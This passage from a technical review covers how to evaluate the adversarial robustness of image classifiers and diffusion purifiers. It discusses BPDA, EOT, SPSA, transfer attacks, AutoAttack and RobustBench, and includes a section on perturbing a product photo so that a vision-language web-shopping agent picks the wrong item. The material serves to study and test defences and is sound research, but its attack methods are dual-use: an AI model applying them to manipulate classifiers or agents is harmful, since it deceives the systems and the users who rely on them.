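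| Attack | Mean filter | JPEG | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the classifier alone | 31.4% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| BPDA with the identity, plus EOT | 77.6% | 54.2% | 15.8% |
| PGDTransfer | 94.2% | 82.2% | 63.6% |

Changing the source of the gradient raised success by 17 points on the mean filter and by 48 on DiffPure.

### PGD with EOT against AutoAttack

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack, which many researchers treat as the standard test for adversarially trained models. Lee and Kim found that AutoAttack was much weaker than PGD with EOT against purifiers, even with the better gradients. At 8/255, DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 46.84% under PGD with EOT. An older purifier called ADP kept 59.53% and 33.48%. The gap was much smaller under an L2 budget of 0.5, where DiffPure kept 81.70% under AutoAttack and 79.45% under PGD with EOT.

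Lee and Kim say little about the cause beyond noting that AutoAttack may not suit randomised defences. Two features of AutoAttack probably matter. It adjusts its step size according to whether the loss has been rising, but a purifier's loss varies between runs even on the same image. It also stops attacking an image once the defence misclassifies it, which a randomised defence can do by chance. PGD with EOT keeps pushing the average loss up for all 200 steps.

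In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) built one purifier on a diffusion model and another on a masked autoencoder, a network that fills in missing patches of an image. The diffusion version had 64.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 50.57% under PGD with EOT, while the autoencoder version had 40.65% and 40.53%. Because the two attacks were about equally effective against the autoencoder version, something about the diffusion version must have hindered AutoAttack, rather than a general weakness against purifiers.

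The choice of attack can reverse a comparison with adversarial training. Nguyen and colleagues tested their purifier, NADD, alongside an adversarially trained model by Gowal and colleagues, with the same type of classifier:

| Defence | PGD | AutoAttack | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| NADD | 59.52% | 71.09% | 59.52% |
| Adversarial training | 66.01% | 63.38% | 63.38% |

NADD leads by almost eight points under AutoAttack but trails by almost four on the lower figure. Robust accuracy is a worst-case measure, so the lower figure is fairer to compare. Dou and colleagues compare their purifiers with adversarial training under AutoAttack alone, where their best purifier reaches 75.83% robust accuracy. Its accuracy is only 62.13% under PGD with EOT, so most of its apparent lead over adversarial training comes from the choice of attack.

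### Does the robustness come from randomness?

DiffPure's designers credited the added noise with bringing adversarial and clean images together. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* mentions a different account, in which randomness is the main source of a purifier's robustness. On this view, attacks fail mainly because the attacker cannot know which random path the image will take, and much less because the purifier has removed the perturbation.

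In Li and colleagues' comparison of samplers with 100 reverse steps, DDPM had 45.83% robust accuracy and DDIM had 41.21%. DDIM adds no noise during the reverse process, so fresh noise at every step added about five points at most. Both versions kept the random noise at the start, so the test does not show what would happen without it.

In the same experiment, DDIM with a single reverse step still had 41.41% robust accuracy, and 91.80% accuracy without an attack. The gradient through the 100-step chain took a lot of computation, but the extra steps added little protection that survived a strong attack. A one-step purifier is also much easier to test properly.

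Nguyen and colleagues found a larger benefit from randomness. Adding more noise during the reverse process made NADD considerably more robust to L∞ attacks, although too much reduced robustness to L2 attacks. They averaged the attack's gradients over 20 draws per step at every noise level. More noise makes that average less accurate, so some of the gain may reflect a weaker attack. Repeating the test with more draws at the highest noise levels would help separate the two effects.

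Because the purifier is random, the result also depends on how the system combines several runs into one answer. Suppose an altered image fools the purifier on 40% of runs, always with the same wrong label. A majority vote over five runs lowers the error rate from 40% to 32%. If the image fools the purifier on 60% of runs, the same vote raises the error rate to 68%. Voting therefore helps only when an image fools the purifier on fewer than half of runs, and makes errors more likely above that point. An evaluation needs to combine runs in the same way as the deployed system.

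### DiffAttack, DiffHammer and DiffBreak

Several attacks designed for diffusion purifiers followed Lee and Kim's work. They differ mainly in what they try to maximise:

- **DiffAttack** (2023) adds a loss on the intermediate images, which pushes the reverse process off course before it reaches the classifier.
- **DiffHammer** (2024) replaces the plain average of EOT with an objective modelled on expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and optimising with those estimates.
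- **DiffBreak** (2025) limits how different the altered image looks, using a learned measure called LPIPS, and does not limit the change to each pixel value. It also tests purifiers under a majority vote over several purified copies.

*Shared Vulnerabilities* compared the three attacks in its transfer test at 4/255, using the same three-step purifier to compute the gradients. DiffHammer fooled DiffPure on 47.2% of the images, DiffBreak on 53.0% and DiffAttack on 60.0%. The study's own attack, which uses no special loss, fooled it on 63.6%.

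This comparison is weak evidence for which attack is strongest, because it comes from the designers of a competing method and measures transfer, while the other attacks were mainly meant for white-box use. DiffBreak also had a different kind of limit, which the researchers could match only approximately. Still, all four attacks did far better than BPDA with the identity, which reached 15.8%, so a usable gradient through a purifier seems to matter more than the refinements added to it.

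### What newer purifiers change

ADBM, Li and colleagues' own defence, starts from a weakness in DiffPure. An ordinary diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise from clean images, so nothing in its training teaches it to remove an adversarial perturbation as well. Li and colleagues fine-tune the model on adversarial images. If e is the perturbation and z the Gaussian noise, the network learns to predict

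z + cₜ · e

instead of z alone. The weight cₜ is about 3 at step 100, with the noise schedule above, and shrinks to zero as the reverse process approaches the finished image. The network therefore learns to treat the perturbation as part of the noise. On average, ADBM was 4.4 percentage points more robust than DiffPure on CIFAR-10, with similar accuracy on unaltered images.

NADD adds much more noise than DiffPure, then pulls the image back towards the input to preserve its content. The result has to be close enough to the input to keep its class, but not so close that the perturbation returns. The pull therefore has to stop before the end of the reverse process. When Nguyen and colleagues continued it to the end, the model rebuilt the perturbation and robust accuracy was close to zero. They could compute NADD's full gradient because it needs fewer than 38 steps.

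Dou and colleagues' purifier changes the image so that a model can more easily reconstruct missing patches from the visible ones. Their best version uses a diffusion model called MaskDiT, which they fine-tuned with a classification loss.

The table gives results published in 2025 and 2026 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Each attack was PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, on 512 images. ADDT is another method that fine-tunes the diffusion model.

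| Purifier | Reported by | Classifier | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBM | Dou and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.90% | 47.70% |
| ADDT with DiffPure | Dou and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.94% | 55.76% |
| NADD | Nguyen and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 90.22% | 59.52% |
| Fine-tuned MaskDiT version | Dou and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 93.11% | 62.13% |

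These figures cannot be used to rank the purifiers, even though the settings look identical. The classifiers differ, the samples of 512 images may differ, and an attack has to fit each purifier's design to be equally strong. Such details can change the results even for a single defence. Dou and colleagues list DiffPure at 42.20%, while Li and colleagues measured 45.83% with their main settings and 42.16% with a five-step DDIM sampler, so the two papers may have listed different versions of it.

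The 62.13% figure should be read with particular care. In Dou and colleagues' formula, each cleaning step moves every pixel value by a fixed amount, in a direction given by the sign of a gradient. The derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists, so the exact gradient of each cleaning step is the same as that of the identity, apart from clipping. Dou and colleagues say that they used exact gradients, which for this defence may amount to BPDA with the identity. An attack that replaced the sign with a smooth function would be a more convincing test.

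There is less evidence on larger images. Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% robust accuracy for NADD on ImageNet at 4/255, compared with 38.71% for DiffPure, but both figures come from AutoAttack, which overstated NADD's robustness on CIFAR-10 by more than 11 points relative to PGD with EOT.

### Transfer attacks on DiffPure

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues includes DiffPure among its targets, with a budget of 16/255 and an undefended ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table compares attack success on DiffPure with that on the seven ordinary models.

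| Attack | DiffPure | Mean of seven ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 8.7% | 19.6% |
| MI-FGSM | 13.3% | 34.3% |
| FGSM | 15.8% | 28.5% |
| TIM | 32.3% | 31.1% |
| PI-FGSM | 38.3% | 38.7% |
| MEF | 44.3% | 86.7% |
| OPS | 88.9% | 96.5% |

DiffPure resisted most attacks much better than the ordinary models did, and it resisted MEF much better than HGD did. Momentum raised I-FGSM's success by less than five points, and MI-FGSM did slightly worse than single-step FGSM.

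TIM and PI-FGSM stand out because they worked about as well on DiffPure as on ordinary models. Both tend to produce smooth perturbations, TIM by blurring and PI-FGSM by spreading part of each change over the surrounding pixels. This smoothness would help the perturbations survive, because random noise hides fine detail more thoroughly than broad patches of light and dark. The benchmark did not test this explanation directly.

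OPS was far more successful than the other attacks. No other attack in the benchmark's gradient-based or input-transformation groups exceeded 46.5% success on DiffPure, so an evaluator who left out OPS would have reached a very different conclusion. The benchmark's perturbation budget is also large. At a smaller budget of 4/255, the attack in *Shared Vulnerabilities* fooled DiffPure on 63.6% of the images, but the attacker knew the classifier's parameters and had a similar purifier. When the attacker used a mean filter instead of the similar purifier, success fell to 7.4%.

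### Purifiers for AI agents that read web pages

Most tests of diffusion purifiers use small or medium-sized photographs with one main object. In November 2026, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* tested them on an AI agent that reads whole web pages. The agent, built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, had to choose a requested product from five on a shop page. The attacker altered the photograph of one wrong product to make the agent choose it. With a budget of 64/255, the changes were visible but the products were still recognisable.

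The main purifier was a version of Divide-and-Conquer, which adds more noise to the regions that the model attends to most. The original method takes 200 denoising steps, or about 46 seconds per page. A four-step version took about one second and was just as robust to an attacker unaware of the defence. The table compares that attacker with one who optimised through the defence.

| Defence | Pages | Unaware attacker | Aware attacker |
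|---|---|---|---|
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 60 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| The same with more noise outside the attended regions | 60 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| One fixed noise level | 60 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| SSNI, which estimates the noise level from the input | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP, which decides from the input when to stop adding noise | 20 | 25.0% | 10.0% |

In tests on 60 pages, the diffusion purifiers did much better against the aware attacker than JPEG compression and random noise. But the aware attack used 120 gradients for each perturbation (60 steps with two draws per step), while tests on CIFAR-10 now use 4,000. The study reports its figures as upper bounds, and with 60 pages, the 57.5% figure has a 95% interval from 45% to 70%.

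More noise outside the attended regions appeared to raise accuracy against the aware attacker by 23 points. The extra noise may remove more of the perturbation, but it also makes the attacker's gradient, which is averaged over only two draws, less reliable. The results don't show how much each effect contributed.

Estimating the attack from the input did not help. Against the unaware attacker, SSNI had 56.7% accuracy on the full set of 60 pages, compared with 75.0% for a fixed noise level that had the same accuracy on unaltered pages. Smooth perturbations were again difficult because they resembled ordinary image content, so SSNI's estimate hardly changed when they were present. Four-step Divide-and-Conquer left a median of 91% of a smooth perturbation's energy in the photograph.

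Purifiers can also degrade images that haven't been attacked. Diffusion models usually work at a fixed size, so earlier designs shrink the input first. On TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, shrinking the image to 256 × 256 pixels lowered the agent's accuracy by 35.7 percentage points without any attack. Purifying the full-size image in overlapping tiles lowered accuracy by 4.0 points when the agent took a vote over 20 runs, and by 10.8 points when the researchers averaged the scores of four runs.

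## What does a black-box test reveal that a white-box test does not?

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. They can query the defended system as often as they like, ignore its gradients, or try examples computed on another model. The best white-box attack should therefore fool the system on at least as many images as the best black-box attack with the same budget. If a black-box attack does better, the white-box attack has missed some adversarial examples, often because of gradient masking.

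Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks image by image, because averages can hide images on which the black-box attack succeeds and the white-box attack fails. Suppose PGD fools a model on 40 of 100 images and a query attack fools it on 35. PGD looks stronger, as a white-box attack should. But if PGD failed on 15 of those 35 images, the two attacks together break 55, and robust accuracy is at most 45% instead of 60%. Those 15 images are also the best place to look for the fault in the white-box attack. One or two such images would not be a concern, since both searches involve chance.

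The same reasoning applies among black-box attackers. An attacker who sees the model's scores can ignore them and use only the label, so the best attack with scores should do at least as well as the best one without. Suya and colleagues, who surveyed 164 black-box attacks, found that current methods fall short of this when a service returns scores only for the few most probable classes. Their own attack for such services beat earlier ones but still did worse than attacks that see only the label.

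### Estimating a gradient from queries

To test defences whose gradients were missing or useless, Uesato and colleagues used simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), an optimisation method from 1992. It needs only the model's output scores. Each step of the attack works as follows:

1. Draw a random vector v with one entry per pixel value, each either +1 or −1.
2. Run the defended model on x + hv and on x − hv, where h is a small number, and compute the loss for both.
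3. Divide the difference between the two losses by 2h and multiply the result by v. This gives a rough estimate of the gradient.
4. Repeat for n random vectors, average the estimates, take a step and project the image back into the budget, as in PGD.

Suppose an image has two pixels and the loss has a true gradient of (3, 1). With the random vector v = (+1, +1), the loss rises at a rate of 3 + 1 = 4, and multiplying this rate by v gives the estimate (4, 4). With v = (+1, −1), the rate is 3 − 1 = 2 and the estimate is (2, −2). The average of the two estimates is (3, 1), which matches the true gradient. In a real image, each pixel's estimate includes the effects of thousands of other pixels, so the attack needs many random vectors before these effects cancel.

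SPSA can also detect changes that a derivative misses. For example, the filter that rounds pixel values to the nearest 0.1 has a derivative of zero at 0.445. With h = 0.01, however, the filter returns 0.5 for the higher value and 0.4 for the lower one, so SPSA measures a slope of 5. At 0.43 it still measures zero. If pixel values are spread evenly, about one in five is close enough to a jump for SPSA to detect it, and the average slope is 1. BPDA gets the same slope by substituting the identity function for the filter, but SPSA measures it without the attacker knowing what the filter does.

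### What stronger attacks found

A model's obscurity to an attack is the gap between its true adversarial risk and the risk that the attack measures. A stronger attack gives a minimum for this gap. If the weaker attack leaves 75% accuracy and the stronger one leaves 10%, the model's obscurity to the weaker attack is at least 65 percentage points.

The table compares Uesato and colleagues' own attacks with their versions of the original tests. The budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 for PixelDefend and adversarial training, and 2/255 on ImageNet for the other defences.

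| Defence | Original style of test | Accuracy | New attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | FGSM, transferred from the bare classifier | 75% | SPSA | Below 10% |
| JPEG compression | PGD, transferred from the bare classifier | 15% | SPSA | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Attack on 21 fixed combinations | 36% | Fresh random draws at each step | About 1% |
| HGD | Transfer from the bare classifier | 75% | PGD through the whole system | 0% |
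| Adversarial training | PGD | 47% | SPSA | 51% |

PixelDefend is a clear case of gradient masking. Its designers tried a gradient attack on the complete defence, but the gradient vanished in the long cleaning process. Their strongest attack was FGSM, a single-step attack, computed on the classifier alone. It beat an attack with full access to the defence, which was a sign that the white-box attack had failed.

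SPSA then reduced accuracy by at least 65 points. Uesato and colleagues could test only 100 images, but a drop this large cannot be due to chance. They also used a faster version of PixelDefend, so the exact figures might differ for the original. They warn that a longer search could find more adversarial examples.

If a defence doesn't obviously mask gradients, a black-box attack should find few adversarial examples that a white-box attack missed. This was the case for adversarial training. SPSA was slightly weaker than PGD overall, and only 0.2% of the images, about two in the sample of 1,000, were ones where SPSA succeeded and PGD failed. This makes severe masking less likely but doesn't rule it out, because both attacks could have missed the same adversarial examples. Uesato and colleagues call the result "far from conclusive".

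### Scores, labels and the number of queries

Square Attack also uses the model's scores, but it doesn't estimate a gradient. It picks a square region of the image at random, shifts the colours there as far as the budget allows, and keeps the change if the loss rises.

Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, SPSA reduced accuracy to below 5% after 2,048 queries and to 0% within 32,768. ImageNet photographs have many more pixels and need more queries. The table shows the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-50 at a budget of 2/255, after up to 300 steps. ZOO is an older attack that estimates the gradient one pixel value at a time.

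| Estimates averaged per step | SPSA | ZOO |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 72% |
| 512 | 21% | 69% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 10% |

A query attack with too few samples can make an undefended model look fairly robust. Evaluators have the model on their own computers, so they can run many more queries than most attackers. Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 random vectors per step for up to 100 steps. Each vector takes two evaluations, so an attack could use about 1.6 million evaluations per image, although many attacks finished in fewer than ten steps.

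The Boundary Attack needs only the model's predicted label. It starts from an image that the model labels differently from the original, such as a picture of something else, and moves towards the original in small random steps. It rejects any step that makes the model return the original's correct label, so it ends with a misclassified image close to the original. Carlini and colleagues report that the changes it finds are often about as small as those from the best white-box attacks, but it takes many more queries. They consider more than 100,000 queries normal for a black-box attack.

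Label-only attacks are slow, but a defence is less likely to block them by accident. If a system rounds its scores heavily, SPSA may find no difference in score between two nearby images, but the Boundary Attack can still run because it uses only the label. Randomised defences are a problem for both score-based and label-only attacks, because the output can change between queries for the same image. According to Carlini and colleagues, the gradient-free attacks available in 2019 did poorly against such defences, so a failed attack was weak evidence of robustness.

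### What surviving a transfer attack shows

A transfer attack can fail because the target is robust or because the surrogate is too different from it. Uesato and colleagues point out that a model with no robustness can score anywhere between zero and its ordinary accuracy under transfer attacks.

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) measured how far transfer attacks can fall short. The study attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet images with a maximum perturbation of 4/255, and counted an attack as successful only if it changed the model's prediction.

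| Attack | What the attacker uses | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | The model's parameters | 43.84% |
| Square | Its scores | 16.05% |
| SignFlip | Its labels | 4.29% |
| MI-FGSM | An ordinary surrogate | 1.68% |

The attacks succeed less often when the attacker has less access to the target, so these averages do not indicate masking. But an evaluator who ran only MI-FGSM would conclude that the model keeps its answer on 98% of the images, even though AutoAttack changes it on 44%.

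A surrogate that resembles the target makes the test more demanding. Against Swin-L, a much stronger adversarially trained model, the GHOST attack succeeded on 0.53% of the images with an ordinary surrogate and 8.16% with an adversarially trained one. BASES queries the target to adjust how much weight it gives each of several surrogates. Its success rate rose from 1.26% to 12.55% when Djilani and colleagues gave it adversarially trained surrogates, one of which was a smaller Swin model trained by the same method as the target. Its success rate was still only about half of AutoAttack's 25.98%.

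The effect reversed for an undefended ResNet-50, where ordinary surrogates had success rates 35 points higher on average than robust ones. Surrogates that are only mildly robust, like those in the earlier comparison, can also help against ordinary targets. An evaluator should therefore try both ordinary and robust surrogates.

Carlini and colleagues sensibly suggest starting with the undefended model as the surrogate, but this may not be enough. HGD uses the same classifier as its undefended version, yet adversarial examples computed on that classifier barely reduced HGD's accuracy. For a defence that cleans images, the surrogate probably needs a similar cleaning step.

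Black-box tests can also show how easily an outsider could find a model's weaknesses, which white-box accuracy doesn't measure. Djilani and colleagues tested a defence that combines an adversarially trained model with an ordinary one. AutoAttack had a 25.48% success rate against it, the lowest among the nine defended models. Yet several transfer attacks, including MI-FGSM, fooled it more often than they fooled models with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suspect that its ordinary component shares weaknesses with the ordinary surrogate models used to craft the transferred examples. AutoAttack may also have missed some adversarial examples. Checking whether the transferred examples succeeded on images where AutoAttack failed would help distinguish these explanations.

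### How much of a 40% success rate is ordinary error?

In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, even weak transfer attacks appear to fool an adversarially trained model on about 40% of images (FGSM 40.0%, I-FGSM 39.7%, MI-FGSM 40.6%). But these figures include errors the model would make without an attack, and the benchmark doesn't report accuracy on unaltered images.

The model comes from *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), which trained two ImageNet versions, with budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. They misclassified 39.10% and 44.55% of unaltered validation images, respectively. The benchmark doesn't specify which version it used, and its 1,000 images may be easier or harder than the full validation set. Still, ordinary errors could account for nearly all of the 40%.

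The benchmark's results support this. Momentum raised I-FGSM's mean success by almost 15 points on the seven ordinary models but by less than one point on the adversarially trained model. Every untargeted attack on that model scored at least 38.4%, so there may be a minimum score near that level.

We can use this lowest score as a rough estimate of ordinary error. If c is the ordinary error rate, s is the reported success rate, and the attack corrects none of the model's existing errors, then the share of correctly classified images that the attack breaks is

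(s − c) / (1 − c).

The next table applies this to the adversarially trained model (c = 38.4%) and to a model protected by randomised smoothing (c = 26.2%, again the lowest score), both at a budget of 16/255.

| Attack | Adversarial training, reported | Estimated share broken | Smoothing, reported | Estimated share broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 40.0% | 3% | 26.8% | 1% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 4% | 27.4% | 2% |
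| MEF | 47.6% | 15% | 41.2% | 20% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 37% | 69.4% | 59% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 53% | 85.7% | 81% |

These estimates would be higher if the true ordinary error were lower, but they still change the comparison between the models. Under weak attacks, the smoothed model seems safer than the adversarially trained one because it makes fewer ordinary errors, but under OPS and DRA it misclassifies a much larger share of the images it would otherwise get right.

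The smoothed model's failures don't contradict its mathematical guarantee. Moving every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by 16/255 shifts the image by an L2 distance of about 24, while smoothing guarantees for ImageNet usually cover distances of a few units at most.

The weak transfer attacks reveal little compared with white-box attacks. Wong and colleagues attacked the model trained at 2/255 with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts, also at 2/255, and its accuracy fell from 60.90% to 43.43%. The model misclassified about 29% of the images it had previously classified correctly. The MI-FGSM transfer attack achieved this for only an estimated 4%, with a budget eight times as large.

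Ordinary errors have little effect on the results of targeted attacks, because a model seldom picks the attacker's chosen label by accident. Against the adversarially trained model, every targeted attack in the benchmark except OPS succeeded on at most 0.3% of the images. OPS succeeded on 45.2%. That result needs checking, because OPS did worse against the ordinary models, which should be easier to fool.

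### Which test is more realistic?

Suya and colleagues call black-box attacks a more practical threat to many deployed systems, because operators don't reveal their models. Some attackers cannot send queries either. A malware writer, for example, may have to get a file past a victim's scanner without seeing how it responds to earlier versions. Other attackers face rate limits, fees or the risk that thousands of similar requests will look suspicious. A defence that raised the number of queries an attack needs from 2,000 to 200,000 could stop many of them, but a white-box test would not measure this benefit.

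The objection to such a defence is that it depends on a secret. Even in a black-box test, Carlini and colleagues accept only secrets that are easy to replace and that nobody can learn through queries.

Model parameters meet these conditions poorly. Replacing them requires retraining the model, and adversarial examples that fooled the old version may transfer to the new one. Attackers can also use the target's outputs to fine-tune a surrogate so it behaves more like the target, without seeing the parameters. Operators cannot always limit queries. Suya and colleagues give the example of an encrypted model in a secure part of the attacker's own computer, where the hardware hides the parameters but the attacker can query the model without limit.

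For adversarially trained models, the two kinds of test often give similar rankings of defences. Djilani and colleagues found that models more resistant to AutoAttack were generally more resistant to black-box attacks too, although this trend disappeared among the few most resistant models. A white-box test is therefore informative even for an operator who worries only about attackers without access to the model's internals.

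Success rates can still differ greatly, so a report of a black-box result should state what the attacker could see, how many queries they could make and which surrogates they had. Square's 16% success rate on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 is relevant to an operator whose attackers can see scores but not parameters. If the parameters leak, AutoAttack's 44% is the better guide.

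## Is a standard set of attacks enough?

An evaluator who chooses the step size, the loss and the black-box attack by hand can make a mistake with each choice, and has often also designed the defence. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which replaces these choices with four attacks whose settings stay the same for every model. Croce and Hein built it because even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines sometimes tested their defences poorly. They present it as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

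### The four attacks in AutoAttack

| Attack | What it does | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Runs PGD with automatic step sizes on the cross-entropy loss | 100 steps |
| APGD-T | Runs the same method with a targeted loss based on the logits | 100 steps for each of nine target labels |
| FAB-T | Looks for the smallest change that produces a target label | 100 steps for each of nine target labels |
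| Square | Changes random square regions, using only the model's scores | 5,000 queries |

The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the targets there include every wrong class. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, so an image that no attack breaks has been through 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries.

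APGD, short for Auto-PGD, differs from ordinary PGD mainly in how it sets the step size η. It also keeps a little momentum, so each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move:

zₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)) ),

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + 0.75·(zₜ₊₁ − xₜ) + 0.25·(xₜ − xₜ₋₁) ).

The step size starts at 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range in one step. In a run of 100 steps, APGD reviews it after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

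1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
2. The step size stayed the same at the last review, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, APGD returns to the best image found so far. At a budget of 8/255, for example, the first 22 steps use a step size of 16/255. If only 16 of them raise the loss, APGD goes back to its best image and continues with 8/255. Halving the step size also breaks the cycles that PGD gets stuck in with a fixed step size. An attack that alternates between two points raises the loss on only half of its steps, so it fails the 75% test.

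### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Very large logits can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish. The margin loss resists this much better, but its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore divided the margin by another difference between logits. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

DLR = −( Z_y − maxᵢ≠y Zᵢ ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎ ),

where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the true class has a logit of 10 and the next two classes have 8 and 5, the loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4. With every logit 100 times larger, it is −200/500, which is again −0.4. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the model is right and becomes positive when the model is wrong.

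APGD-T uses a targeted version of the loss. Its numerator uses the difference between the logits of the true class and the target class, and its denominator replaces Z₍₃₎ with the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits. The targeted loss therefore needs at least four classes.

Croce and Hein tested the step-size rule and the loss separately on 43 models. For each loss, they compared APGD with six versions of PGD, using three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. Most of the exceptions had masked gradients and were easiest to break with a very large fixed step.

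The table gives the average robust accuracy over the 43 models. The PGD column uses the version that most often did best, which had momentum and a step size of ε/4.

| Loss | PGD | APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

On average, changing the loss mattered more than automating the step size. DLR and the margin loss gave similar averages, but DLR's worst failures were less severe. On individual models, the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than five points lower.

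### Counting the worst case for each image

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks fools the model. If one attack fools a model on images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another on images 21 to 50, each alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but together they give 50%. Reporting the average or the better of the two results would miss 20 broken images.

The next table shows how this works on four CIFAR-10 defences at a budget of about 8/255. One is Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, and two are 2019 defences by Atzmon and colleagues and by Wang and Zhang. The fourth, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs survive, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is of little use, as the designers intended.

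| Accuracy under | Adversarial training | Atzmon and colleagues | Wang and Zhang | k-winners-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.14% | 81.30% | 92.80% | 79.28% |
| APGD-CE | 44.75% | 79.67% | 59.09% | 39.99% |
| APGD-T | 44.28% | 41.16% | 33.61% | 32.34% |
| FAB-T | 44.75% | 40.73% | 31.19% | 79.28% |
| Square | 53.10% | 47.99% | 64.22% | 20.44% |
| All four, per image | 44.04% | 40.22% | 29.35% | 18.50% |
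| The original paper's attacks | 47.04% | 43.17% | 58.6% | 52.4% |

The attacks gave similar results on the adversarially trained model, and combining them gained only a quarter of a point. On the other models, at least one attack failed badly. FAB-T broke no images protected by k-winners-take-all, while Square, which uses no gradients, did best. APGD-T was the most dependable of the four. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack in the suite, whereas each of the others was at least 59 points behind on some model.

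Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for 48 of them, and the difference exceeded ten points for 13. For the remaining model, the suite's result was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from a test using 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

### RobustBench and its admission rules

Results are easier to compare when every paper uses the same test. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up a public leaderboard, *RobustBench*, on this basis. They run AutoAttack on each submitted model themselves, with fixed L∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. A submission needs a public paper and the trained model, though entries without the model can appear temporarily, marked as unverified.

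RobustBench excludes three kinds of defence, because AutoAttack's result for them could be far too high:

- **Models whose gradients are zero**, such as those that round their inputs. Gradient attacks fail on them, and an attack that uses BPDA needs a stand-in chosen for the particular defence.
- **Models that make random choices.** Their answers vary between runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy changes, and averaging gradients is not always enough to attack them.
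- **Models that run an optimisation for each input.** Computing gradients through that optimisation is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Croce and colleagues acknowledged that these rules may bias the leaderboard. They preferred a reliable test of some defences to an unreliable test of all of them, and said they would relax the rules if standard tests for the excluded kinds of defence appeared.

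The suite can overestimate the robustness of even a defence that meets the rules. On k-winners-take-all, Square lowered accuracy by more than ten points after the gradient attacks had finished. Croce and colleagues took this as a warning and ran Square from 30 random starts instead of one, which cut accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. The leaderboard also lists the lowest accuracy found for each model by any attack.

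Tramèr and colleagues designed a stronger attack specifically for this defence. At each step, they averaged the gradient over 20,000 random changes to the image to smooth out the jumps in the loss. The attack reduced accuracy to 0.16% on an adversarially trained version for which the designers had reported 50.0%. AutoAttack had revealed most of this overstatement without any tuning, but the accuracy it measured was still too high.

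### Current results

The best CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench now exceed 70% robust accuracy. *Auto-ART* (2026) gives 70.69% for one of the leading entries, published in 2023. The leader in 2021 had 66.56%, so progress has been slow. In both cases, the attacker can still fool the model on about three images in ten. Robust models are also still less accurate than ordinary models on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares the two, found that recent RobustBench entries have narrowed this gap but that it is still substantial, especially on CIFAR-100.

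*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares AutoAttack with 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255. One of the stronger models, a ConvNeXt-S, had an accuracy of 75.0% without an attack, 56.1% under PGD and 53.6% under AutoAttack. Across 11 models, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD.

Differences of this size can change a ranking. A WideResNet-50-2 from 2024 had 48.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 46.0% for a small transformer called XCiT-S12. Under AutoAttack, the WideResNet lost its lead, with 42.4% accuracy compared with 43.1% for XCiT-S12. The new gap is only seven images, which is too few to say which model is better.

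A standard suite also helps researchers who don't specialise in attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) mainly examines whether outsiders can recover a model's training data, but it also uses AutoAttack to measure robustness. Fixed settings give researchers fewer opportunities to tune an attack badly, or to stop tuning once the result looks good.

### Where a fixed suite fails

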